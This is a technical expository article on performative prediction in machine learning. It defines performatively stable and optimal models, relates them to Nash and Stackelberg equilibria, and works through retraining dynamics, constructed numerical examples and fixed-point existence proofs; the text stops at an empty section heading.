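# Performative stability: existence, retraining and the link to Nash equilibrium

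## What changes when a prediction alters the data it is judged on?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. A high credit-risk score can raise the interest on a loan, and with it the chance of default. A navigation app that reports an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the term "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as saying "I apologise" does. A central idea of the field is performative stability. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that appear once it is in use, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

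### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning treats a population as a probability distribution D over pairs z = (x, y). Here x is a list of features, such as a person's income and number of credit lines, and y is an outcome, such as whether that person defaulted on a loan. A model is a rule with adjustable parameters θ that turns features into a prediction. If the prediction is a category, "accept" or "reject" for instance, the model is a classifier. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) puts a number on how badly model θ does on case z, and the risk of θ is its average loss over the population:

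Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z drawn from D.

Learning then means finding the θ with the lowest risk, using a sample to approximate D. This assumes that θ does not affect D, so the population stays the same even when an analyst deploys a model and later replaces it with another.

This is a poor assumption for a bank. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default, which makes default more likely. As a constructed example, suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk through the interest rate. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. If it raises its prediction to 15%, then 17.5% default. Each prediction matches the default rate observed before the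 bank adopted it, but is too low once the bank uses it to set interest rates.

Kehrenberg and colleagues separate this effect from a second, which they consider harder to fix. The interest rate changes outcomes, and the bank could perhaps deal with that by predicting default risk for each possible rate. But customers may also change their features, such as their payment patterns, once they know that a model uses them, and that breaks the correlations in the historical data.

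To cover both cases, Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes observed when model θ is deployed. The definition does not specify how deployment changes the data. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that would result from intervening to set the model's parameters to θ. If the map is constant, the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

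The map depends only on the deployed model, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it, and whatever the bank deployed before. This excludes populations that take a year to work out how a score behaves, and populations that drift for reasons unrelated to the model. The decision-maker generally does not know the map, and observes D(θ) only for the models it has tried.

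The parameters θ now enter the risk in two places, through the loss and through the data. A change to the model that reduces errors on today's borrowers may also change the borrowers, so that the new model does worse on them. Sometimes the prediction is meant to change the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can step in and help. If the help works, students who were predicted to fail will graduate, and the predictions will look wrong.

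### The forecasting problem of 1954

Economists worried about this long before machine learning existed. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the original paper, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 he argued that an economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast.

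In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani addressed this problem for prices, and Herbert Simon addressed it for election polls. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that Simon credited Friedrich Hayek as the source of the problem. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which affects nobody, from a public one, to which people react. Let R(p) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the prediction p. A public prediction comes true if R(p) = p.

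Such a p exists if R is continuous and the outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. R(0) is then at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal of the unit square and ends on or below it. Because R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, and the forecast is correct where it does. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many variables at once. In the bank example, R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p meets the diagonal at p = 0.20, so a forecast of 20% comes true. A forecast can also come true when people react against it. If a poll that gives a candidate the share p sends voters to the other side, so that the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6p, a forecast of 50% is still correct.

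Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that boundedness and continuity are "sufficient, though not necessary", and that the remaining difficulty is private prediction. That seems too optimistic, because public prediction has difficulties of its own. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public prediction may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a correct forecast may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proofs also gave no efficient procedure for finding the forecast. Perdomo provides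 one for predictions that change outcomes but not features, using randomised predictions and without requiring continuity.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the machine learning version in 2020. In this version, a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may react by changing their features as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, such as all linear rules, and perhaps no member of that family predicts well. The framework therefore does not presuppose that perfect private prediction is possible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress. The question becomes whether a model remains the best in its family on the data it brings about, even if it is often wrong.

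### People who respond to the rule

The best-studied source of a distribution map is strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a favourable decision. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) motivate it with the finding that children do better in school when their parents own many books. If an admissions office used the number of books as a feature, parents who learned of the rule could buy books that nobody reads, since books are cheap.

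Their model gives each person, or agent, a small optimisation problem. An agent with features x can move to features x′ and pay the cost c(x, x′). Write f(x′) = 1 if the classifier accepts someone with features x′ and f(x′) = 0 if it rejects them, so that acceptance is worth 1. The agent picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

If staying put has zero cost, an agent the classifier already accepts does not move, and a rejected agent moves to the lowest-cost accepted x′ if that cost is less than 1 and otherwise stays. (Hardt and colleagues score the two decisions as +1 and −1, so the break-even cost in their paper is 2.) Later work has kept this set-up. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions how rational people are, but it starts from the same trade-off between decision and cost. It notes that researchers usually measure the cost by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the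 features' different scales and correlations.

To turn an agent's problem of this kind into a distribution map, we draw a person (x, y) from the population as it was before any classifier, replace x with that person's best x′ against model θ, and leave y unchanged. D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting pairs (x′, y). Keeping y fixed is the usual convention in this literature, but it is also an assumption about the world, in this case that the unread books do not improve the child's schooling.

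Perdomo and colleagues use a smoother variant in their credit simulation. Applicants want to lower a linear risk score ⟨θ, x′⟩, but changing their features from x to x′ subtracts a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) from their benefit. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. Every applicant shifts by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score, and a larger ε reduces the penalty and so increases the shift. The simulation shifts only features that people can alter, such as open credit lines, and not others, such as age.

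### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Once agents respond to the rule, they and the decision-maker are playing a game. A best response is a choice that gives a player the best outcome, given the others' choices. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best response without randomising, so none gains by deviating alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response.

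A constructed example shows the difference between the two. A bank accepts applicants by a whole-number credit score and must set the cutoff at either 5 or 6. Of its 45 applicants, ten score 4 and would default, and 35 score 5 and would repay. Five of those who score 5 cannot change their score. For the other 40 applicants, raising their score by one point costs 0.6, raising it by two points costs 1.2, and acceptance is worth 1. The bank wants to make as many correct decisions as possible.

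If the bank sets the cutoff at 5, the ten weak applicants each buy one point. The bank then accepts all 45 people and is right about 35. If it sets the cutoff at 6, thirty of the good applicants buy a point and get in. The weak applicants would need two points, which cost more than acceptance is worth, so they stay at 4. The bank is right about 40 people and wrong about the five good applicants who could not raise their scores. The table gives the number of correct decisions for each combination of the bank's cutoff and the applicants' scores.

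| | Scores that best respond to cutoff 5 | Scores that best respond to cutoff 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank uses cutoff 5** | 35 | 45 |
| **Bank uses cutoff 6** | 10 | 40 |

If the applicants' scores are fixed, a cutoff of 5 is better for the bank in either column, so the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium has a cutoff of 5 and 35 correct decisions. If the bank moves first, its choice of row also determines the column. A cutoff of 5 then leads to 35 correct decisions and a cutoff of 6 leads to 40, so the bank commits to 6, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The bank must be unable to reverse this choice, because after the applicants have moved, it would prefer to lower the cutoff to 5, accept the five people it turned away and get all 45 decisions right. Applicants who expected this would behave differently from the start.

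Hardt and colleagues look for the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the classifier's designer moves first. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an even simpler example, in which a cutoff of 50 is perfectly accurate if nobody games it, and a designer who anticipates gaming gets perfect accuracy by raising the cutoff to 52. For performative prediction in general, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches Stackelberg equilibria with the models that have the lowest risk on the data they induce, and Nash equilibria with performatively stable models.

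### Three regularity conditions

In the bank example, moving the cutoff by one notch moves thirty people to a new score. Guarantees about retraining generally require data that change less than this in response to the model, and a loss function with a suitable shape. Perdomo and colleagues impose one condition on the distribution map and two on the loss.

The condition on the map is ε-sensitivity: when the model changes a little, the data change by at most ε times as much. This requires a distance between distributions, and the paper uses the earth mover's distance, W₁. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth of total weight one. W₁ is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If 30% of applicants raise their score by one point and the rest stay put, the distance is 0.3. If each distribution is a single point,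 W₁ is just the distance between the points. In symbols, D is ε-sensitive if, for all models θ and φ,

W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖,

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the parameters.

The credit simulation satisfies this condition with the same ε that appears in its cost function. An applicant moves to x − εθ under θ and to x − εφ under φ, and these positions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) interprets ε in another example, where a government subsidises people below a threshold on a poverty score. There ε is proportional to the fraction of people affected by a one-unit change in the threshold, so it is small when few people score near the threshold and large when many do.

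Strong convexity concerns the loss as a function of the model. It requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ > 0. There can then be no flat valley of equally good models: on any fixed distribution one model is best, and the risk grows at least quadratically with distance from it. With ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the model parameters, the condition for all θ, φ and z is

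ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)ᵀ(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖².

With γ = 0 this is ordinary convexity, which permits the valley.

Joint smoothness limits how abruptly the gradient can change. If either the model or the data point moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most β times that distance:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; φ)‖ ≤ β‖θ − φ‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

The second inequality relates the loss to the changing data, so a small shift in the population can affect the fitted model only slightly.

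The squared loss ℓ(z; θ) = ½‖θ − z‖², which Anagnostides and colleagues use for some of their results, is about the simplest case. Its gradient is θ − z, so β = γ = 1. A loss that counts wrong decisions, like the bank's above, meets neither condition, because a tiny change in a cutoff either changes nothing or flips a decision. This is one reason to train classifiers on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which becomes strongly convex once the designer adds a quadratic penalty on large parameters.

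The three constants combine into the performative strength ρ = εβ/γ. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which shifts the average gradient by at most εβ. For a loss with curvature γ, the best model then moves by at most εβ/γ. For the squared loss, ρ equals ε.

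## What is a performatively stable classifier, and why is it a fixed point of retraining?

When a bank refits its credit model, it judges the candidates on data that the current model helped to produce. A formula for this needs one slot for the model in use and another for the model under evaluation. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting quantity the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], for z drawn from D(θ).

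This is the average loss of φ on the data that appear while θ is in use. Some authors write the two arguments in the opposite order, among them Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. When the same model fills both slots, we get the performative risk,

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ),

which is the loss the bank actually incurs after deploying θ.

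The bank's table in the previous section has the same structure, except that it counts correct decisions rather than measuring loss. Each column corresponds to a fixed first argument of DPR, and the diagonal corresponds to the performative risk.

### Stability and optimality

Let Θ be the set of models the decision-maker can choose from. We take it to be closed and convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its members. A model θ in Θ is performatively stable if

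DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) for every φ in Θ,

and performatively optimal if

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(φ, φ) for every φ in Θ.

The conditions differ only in the first argument on the right-hand side. Stability compares θ with other classifiers on the data that θ induces, so a stable θ minimises DPR over the second argument alone. Optimality evaluates each classifier on the data that it induces, so both arguments vary together. In the bank example, a cutoff of 5 is stable but not optimal, and 6 is optimal but not stable.

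Kehrenberg and colleagues draw DPR as a surface over a square, with the model in use along one side and the model under evaluation along the other. Fixing the model in use gives one slice through the surface. A stable model is at the lowest point of its own slice, while an optimal model is at the lowest point on the diagonal, where the two models are the same. Stable models are also on the diagonal, so an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one.

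Stability is also much easier to verify than optimality. The decision-maker deploys θ, collects the data and looks for a model that does better on them. If there is none, θ is stable. To verify that θ is optimal, the decision-maker would need to know how every other model performs on the data that model would induce, most of which the decision-maker has never seen. Kehrenberg and colleagues express this by calling stability a property of a single model.

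Exact stability is unattainable with real data, so the definition needs a tolerance. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) define a model θ as δ-performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) is at most δ above the lowest value of DPR(θ, φ) over all models φ. The excess is how much the decision-maker would reduce its risk by switching to the best model for the current data, if the data stayed the same.

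### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a coin. It shows a mark X, which is +1 or −1, before each flip, and Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model gives heads the score 1/2 + θX, with θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error (Y − 1/2 − θX)². While the model is in use, the coin lands heads with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the coin's bias when θ = 0, and ε is the bias that each unit of θ adds. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling because a higher score for heads makes heads more likely.

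To find DPR(θ, φ), we expand the square (Y − 1/2 − φX)². The term (Y − 1/2)² always equals 1/4, X² always equals 1, and the average of (Y − 1/2)X is μ + εθ. Hence

DPR(θ, φ) = 1/4 − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ².

For a fixed θ this is a parabola in φ with its lowest point at φ = μ + εθ, so retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. The stable model is the one that this rule leaves alone, θ = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimum we have to set φ = θ before minimising, which gives

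PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

with its minimum at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models coincide only if ε = 0, when the data do not react at all.

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the retraining rule is θ → 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to the stable value 0.25. The optimum is 1/3. The table shows how both models perform on the data that each of them induces.

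| Model in use | Loss of θ = 0.25 | Loss of θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0.25** | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| **θ = 1/3** | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

In both rows 0.25 has the lower loss, so it fits the data better whichever of the two models is in use. But the performative risk, shown on the diagonal, is lower for the optimal model (0.1833) than for the stable one (0.1875).

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme. For X = +1, the stable model gives heads a score of 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model gives heads a score of 0.833, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. This mismatch adds 0.0044 to its expected squared error. However, the coin is also more biased under the optimal model and therefore easier to predict, so the part of the loss that comes from the coin's randomness falls from 0.1875 to 0.1789.

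A decision-maker who deployed the optimal model, 1/3, and then retrained would lose this gain. On the data induced by 1/3, the best model is 0.2667, with a loss of 0.1789, which looks like an improvement on 0.1833. Once that model is deployed, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.1860. Further retraining leads to the model 0.25.

### Full retraining

The procedure we have just applied to the coin is called repeated risk minimisation (RRM). The decision-maker deploys a model θₜ, collects the data and chooses the next model θₜ₊₁ to minimise DPR(θₜ, φ) over φ. This is an idealisation, because it assumes the decision-maker sees the whole distribution D(θₜ) and can find the exact minimum. A decision-maker who has only a sample will usually get a slightly different model when refitting a stable one.

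Let G(θ) be the set of models φ that minimise DPR(θ, φ), and suppose first that this set always has exactly one member, as it does for a strongly convex loss. If RRM starts at θ and returns θ, then θ minimises the loss on its own data, which is the definition of stability. Conversely, if θ is stable, it is the only minimiser on its own data, so RRM must return it. The fixed points of RRM are therefore exactly the stable models.

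If there can be several minimisers, we have to say more carefully what a fixed point is. Retraining is then a rule that assigns to each model a set of equally good successors, and a fixed point is a model that belongs to its own set:

θ ∈ G(θ).

This is again the definition of stability, since θ belongs to G(θ) exactly when no model has a lower loss than θ on the data that θ induces. Perdomo and colleagues define stability with an equals sign and allow an arbitrary choice among the minimisers, but their proof that stable models exist uses the set of minimisers. Anagnostides and colleagues define stability as membership in that set.

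The difference matters because a particular run of RRM can leave a stable model. One of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples has the loss βyθ for θ between −1 and 1, and outcomes y = εθ. Then DPR(θ, φ) = εβθφ. If θ is positive, the best φ is −1, and if θ is negative, the best φ is 1, so no nonzero model is stable. If θ = 0, every φ has a loss of zero, so 0 is a minimiser on its own data, tied with every other model, and is the only stable model. Software that breaks the tie in favour of 1 will then alternate between 1 and −1 and never return to 0. A decision-maker who replaces a model only when another is strictly better would stay at 0. With that rule for ties, RRM stays at a model if and only if the model is stable.

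Some ties between minimisers are harmless. Two settings of a neural network's parameters may give identical predictions for everybody, and retraining may well replace one with the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe distribution maps under which people react only to a model's predictions. Under such a map, if the original setting is stable, the replacement is stable too, because it induces the same data and is still a minimiser on them.

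Stable models are useful in practice because they remove the reason to retrain. Organisations commonly refit a model when their data shift, but if the model caused the shift, refitting can cause another. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, motivate stability as the end of this loop. A stable model solves an ordinary learning problem on a fixed dataset, the D(θ) that it induces itself, so the latest data give the decision-maker no reason to change it. Nobody has this dataset at the outset, but *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions (2020)* shows that a range of algorithms that use only the current data are implicitly solving that fixed problem.

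Retraining may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. In the linear example, RRM never reaches the stable model unless it starts there. A later section covers when RRM converges.

### Gradient steps

Fitting a model to completion after every deployment can be expensive. Repeated gradient descent (RGD) takes a single step instead. Write ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) for the gradient of DPR(θ, φ) with respect to its second argument φ, evaluated at φ = θ. It gives the slope of the loss at the current model while the data stay as they are. One step of RGD is

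θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η∇₂DPR(θₜ, θₜ)),

where η > 0 is the step size. Π is the projection onto Θ, which returns the nearest point of Θ in case the step has left it.

Implementations estimate the gradient from samples. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction (2020)* studies two schedules for releasing the updated model. "Greedy deploy" releases the model after each update on a single example. "Lazy deploy" makes several updates between releases, which brings it closer to full retraining.

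To find the fixed points of RGD, we need one fact about projections. If p is the point of a closed convex set Θ nearest to some point u, then

⟨u − p, φ − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every φ in Θ,

where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. If this failed for some φ, we could get closer to u by moving a little from p towards φ. Now suppose that RGD leaves θ unchanged. Then θ is the projection of u = θ − η∇₂DPR(θ, θ), so we can put p = θ in the inequality. The difference u − p is −η∇₂DPR(θ, θ), and dividing by −η gives

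⟨∇₂DPR(θ, θ), φ − θ⟩ ≥ 0 for every φ in Θ.

The argument also works in reverse, so θ is a fixed point of RGD exactly when it satisfies this condition, whatever the step size. The condition means that the loss on the data θ induces does not slope downward at θ in any direction that stays inside Θ. If θ is in the interior of Θ, every direction and its opposite are available, so the gradient must be zero.

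At the edge of Θ, the gradient at a stable point need not be zero. Suppose we allow only values of θ between 0 and 0.2 in the coin example. On the data induced by 0.2, the best unrestricted model is 0.24, so the loss keeps falling as θ rises past 0.2. No permitted model lies in that direction, so 0.2 is stable within this smaller family even though its gradient is −0.08. RGD steps past 0.2, and the projection brings it back.

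A condition of this form is a variational inequality. If a model solves the inequality defined by the data it induces, *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions (2022)* calls it an equilibrium point, and Anagnostides and colleagues call it first-order performatively stable.

For a convex loss, the first-order condition is enough for stability. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so for every φ in Θ,

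DPR(θ, φ) ≥ DPR(θ, θ) + ⟨∇₂DPR(θ, θ), φ − θ⟩ ≥ DPR(θ, θ).

The first inequality is convexity and the second is the fixed-point condition. No φ therefore beats θ on its own data.

Conversely, every stable model is a fixed point of RGD, even if the loss is not convex. Suppose θ is stable but ⟨∇₂DPR(θ, θ), φ − θ⟩ is negative for some φ in Θ. Then a short enough step from θ towards φ lowers the loss on the data θ induces, and the step stays inside Θ because Θ is convex, which contradicts stability. If the loss is convex, RGD has no other fixed points.

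This equivalence can fail once we allow errors. The natural measure of error in the first-order condition is the largest value of ⟨∇₂DPR(θ, θ), θ − φ⟩ over all φ in Θ. This is the largest decrease in risk we would get by moving from θ if the slope at θ stayed constant. For convex losses, it is at least as large as the true decrease. But in their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give an example with a convex loss where, for arbitrarily small δ, there are δ-stable models whose first-order error is at least 1/2. This can happen when θ is just short of a sharp minimum of the loss. Moving to the minimum reduces the risk very little, but extending the slope at θ in a straight line past the minimum to the far end of Θ gives a large predicted decrease.

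### Why RGD does not minimise performative risk

It is easy to mistake RGD for gradient descent on PR. When θ changes, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) changes through both arguments, so its gradient has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = ∇₁DPR(θ, θ) + ∇₂DPR(θ, θ).

The term ∇₁DPR comes from the data's reaction. RGD leaves it out because a decision-maker who sees only the current data cannot compute it. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the two parts of the gradient of PR are −0.1 and 0 at the stable model, 0.25, so PR would still fall if θ increased. At the optimum, 1/3, they are −0.133 and +0.133, which cancel out.

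With one parameter, RGD still descends some function. For the coin, that function is (1 − ε)θ² − 2μθ, whose minimum is the stable model, whereas the performative risk is (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ plus a constant. With more parameters, there may be no such function. Li and Wai take the squared loss ½‖θ − z‖² and data with mean Aθ, where A is a square matrix. The direction ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) is then θ − Aθ, which is not the gradient of any function if A is not symmetric.

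In a constructed example, deploying a model (θ₁, θ₂) produces data with mean (−θ₂, θ₁), which is the model rotated by 90 degrees. The only stable model is (0, 0). RGD with small steps spirals in towards it, but RRM, which sets the model to the data's mean at each step, cycles through four models forever.

### Local stability when the loss is not convex

Many losses of practical interest are not convex, including the loss of a neural network and the share of wrong decisions a classifier makes. A non-convex loss may have several minimisers, and finding even one can be very hard, so researchers often settle for a weaker property.

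Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, call θ locally stable if φ = θ is a local minimum of DPR(θ, φ) as a function of φ (no nearby model does better) or a stationary point (the gradient in φ is zero). Every performatively stable model is locally stable, and if DPR is differentiable in φ, the locally stable models are the fixed points of RGD. Li and Wai allow a tolerance δ, requiring ‖∇₂DPR(θ, θ)‖² ≤ δ.

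Differentiability is a restrictive assumption for classifiers. If every agent knows the cutoff exactly and responds perfectly to it, many of them end up exactly at the cutoff. The error rate then jumps when the cutoff moves, and Jagadeesan and colleagues note that RGD is not well defined.

The definition of local stability also covers quite different situations, because a stationary point can be a local maximum. To see what can happen, consider a constructed example with one parameter θ between −2 and 2 and the loss

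ℓ(z; θ) = (θ² − 1)² − zθ.

When θ is in use, every data point is at z = −κθ, where κ > 0 is the strength of the response. Then

DPR(θ, φ) = (φ² − 1)² + κθφ.

The term (φ² − 1)² has two equal minima, at φ = −1 and φ = 1. The term κθφ raises the loss when φ has the same sign as θ and lowers it when the signs differ. The model with the lowest loss therefore always has the opposite sign to θ, the model in use.

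As a result, no model is stable. If θ is not zero, then −θ has a lower loss than θ on the data that θ induces, by 2κθ². If θ is zero, there is no tilt, and φ = ±1 has a loss of 0 while φ = 0 has a loss of 1.

RGD nevertheless has fixed points. The slope of DPR(θ, φ) in φ is 4φ(φ² − 1) + κθ, which at φ = θ becomes

θ(4θ² − 4 + κ).

This slope is zero at θ = 0 and, for κ below 4, at θ = ±√(1 − κ/4). At the ends of the range, −2 and 2, the slope pushes RGD inwards, so they are not fixed points. With the data held fixed, the curvature of DPR(θ, φ) in φ is 12θ² − 4 at φ = θ. A fixed point θ is a local minimum on its own data if this curvature is positive, and a local maximum if it is negative.

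| Strength of response | Fixed point of RGD | On its own data | RGD with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **κ = 1** | 0 | local maximum | moves away |
| **κ = 1** | ±0.866 | local minimum | moves towards it |
| **κ = 3** | 0 | local maximum | moves away |
| **κ = 3** | ±0.5 | local maximum | moves towards it |

At κ = 1, RGD can get stuck at a local minimum, a familiar problem with gradient methods. At θ = 0.866 the loss is 0.8125, and every nearby model does worse on the same data. But at φ = −1.094, the loss on those data is −0.909. (The term −zθ allows negative losses.) RGD would stay at 0.866 indefinitely, while a full refit would move straight to the lower minimum.

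When κ = 3, gradient descent moves the model back towards θ = 0.5, even though 0.5 has a higher loss than its neighbours on both sides on the data it produces. Deploying 0.5 gives z = −1.5, and on these data the loss is 1.3125 at 0.5, 1.3056 at 0.4 and 1.3096 at 0.6. If the data stayed fixed, gradient descent would move the model away from 0.5. At 0.6, for example, the slope would be −0.036, which would push the model further up. But deploying 0.6 moves z to −1.8, which adds 0.3 to the slope and makes it +0.264. A step of size η = 0.1 then takes the model from 0.6 back to 0.574. By the same reasoning, a step from 0.4 takes it up to 0.414.

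In general, the data's reaction adds κ to the effective curvature for RGD, so at ±0.5 the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and small steps converge. This happens whenever κ is between 8/3 and 4. So even if gradient-based retraining converges, the model may not be a local minimum on its own data. Testing a few nearby models on the data already collected would be an easy way to check.

RRM does not converge. Starting from 0.5 with κ = 3, it goes to −1.151, then 1.292, then −1.317, and approaches a cycle between 1.323 and −1.323. The best model on the data induced by 1.323 is −1.323, and the best model on the data induced by −1.323 is 1.323. Each refit in this cycle has a loss of −4.69 on the data it was fitted to, but 5.81 once the data have responded. The performative risk for κ = 3 is θ⁴ + θ² + 1, so the optimal model is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. That model is also a fixed point of RGD, but after any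 small disturbance RGD moves away from it towards 0.5 or −0.5, where the loss is 1.3125.

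## When does a stable classifier exist?

The existence of a performatively optimal model is fairly easy to guarantee. If the performative risk PR is continuous and Θ is compact (closed and bounded), then some model in Θ minimises PR. A stable model θ is harder to guarantee because it must minimise DPR(θ, ·), a function that itself changes with θ. The previous section's loss with two equal minima showed that sometimes no model does.

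Proofs of existence therefore rely on fixed-point theorems. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one stable model under weak assumptions about the loss. Under stronger assumptions, Banach's theorem also guarantees that the stable model is unique.

### The proof from Kakutani's theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if Θ is compact and convex, the loss is convex in θ and jointly continuous in z and θ, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. The result holds for any finite ε, and the loss need not be strongly convex.

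Recall that G(θ) is the set of models φ that minimise DPR(θ, φ), and that θ is stable if it belongs to G(θ). The set G(θ) is never empty, because a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. It is also convex. If φ and ψ both attain the minimum m, then for any t between 0 and 1

DPR(θ, tφ + (1 − t)ψ) ≤ tm + (1 − t)m = m,

so every model on the line between them is a minimiser too.

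Next we need to know how G(θ) changes with θ. By Berge's maximum theorem, if a continuous function depends continuously on a parameter, its set of minimisers over a fixed compact set has a closed graph. Here, this means that if θₙ converges to θ, and minimisers φₙ in G(θₙ) converge to φ, then φ is in G(θ). This is because DPR(θₙ, φₙ) ≤ DPR(θₙ, ψ) for every n and any other model ψ, and by continuity the inequality holds in the limit.

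The last step of the proof uses Kakutani's theorem. If a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the rule has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own subset. When the rule is G, that point is a stable model. Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which each subset is a single point.

The linear example from the previous section, with loss βyθ and outcome y = εθ, shows why G(θ) must be allowed to be a set. The best model drops from 1 to −1 as θ passes zero. At θ = 0 all models tie, so G(0) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. This interval is a vertical segment in the graph of G, and it crosses the diagonal, where fixed points lie, at the stable model 0. Without the segment, the graph would jump over the diagonal. In general, the closed graph ensures that G includes both ends of such a jump, and convexity ensures that it includes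 the points between them.

A simpler proof is unlikely. Anagnostides and colleagues encode fixed-point problems as questions about stability. In the simplest version, we take any Lipschitz function T from Θ to itself, place all the data at T(θ) and use the squared loss. The best model on those data is T(θ), so the stable models are exactly the fixed points of T. A proof that stable models exist would therefore also prove Brouwer's theorem for such functions.

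### A jump in the data

Perdomo and colleagues show that the map needs some regularity, using the squared loss (y − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 0 if θ ≥ 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The best model is then 0 if the model in use is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is below 1/2, so no model is stable and RRM alternates between 1 and 0. The graph of G is not closed, because the best model is 1 for every θ just below 1/2 but 0 at 1/2.

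Replacing the jump with a steep slope restores the stable model. As a constructed example, let the outcome fall linearly from 1 at θ = 0.49 to 0 at θ = 0.51. The map is now 50-sensitive, and θ = 1/2 is stable because it produces the outcome 1/2. A stable model exists for any finite slope. But RRM still alternates between 1 and 0 if it starts at either.

Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps in D(θ) arise in practice whenever institutions act on thresholds, which seems too broad. They cite Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and a student's chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. But a jump in each student's outcome need not produce a jump in D(θ). If students' scores are spread out smoothly, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the overall distribution changes only slightly.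 D(θ) jumps when many people cross together, as in the example above, where everyone receives the same prediction.

Conversely, ε-sensitivity does not always rule out a jump in the risk. The proof needs DPR to be continuous in the model in use, and this can fail if the data are unbounded. The earth mover's distance hardly notices a tiny amount of probability far away, but a loss that grows quadratically may notice it a great deal. In a constructed example with θ between 0 and 1, let z equal 1/θ with probability θ² and 0 otherwise, and let z always be 0 when θ = 0. This map is 3-sensitive. Take the loss

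ℓ(z; φ) = 2z²φ + (φ − 1)²,

which is continuous, and convex in φ. For every θ above zero, z² has mean 1, so the average loss is φ² + 1 and the best model is 0. For θ = 0 the loss is (φ − 1)² and the best model is 1. Again no model is stable, although the example meets every condition in the proposition as stated. Bounded data would close this gap, and so would joint smoothness, which this loss lacks.

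### An unbounded set of models

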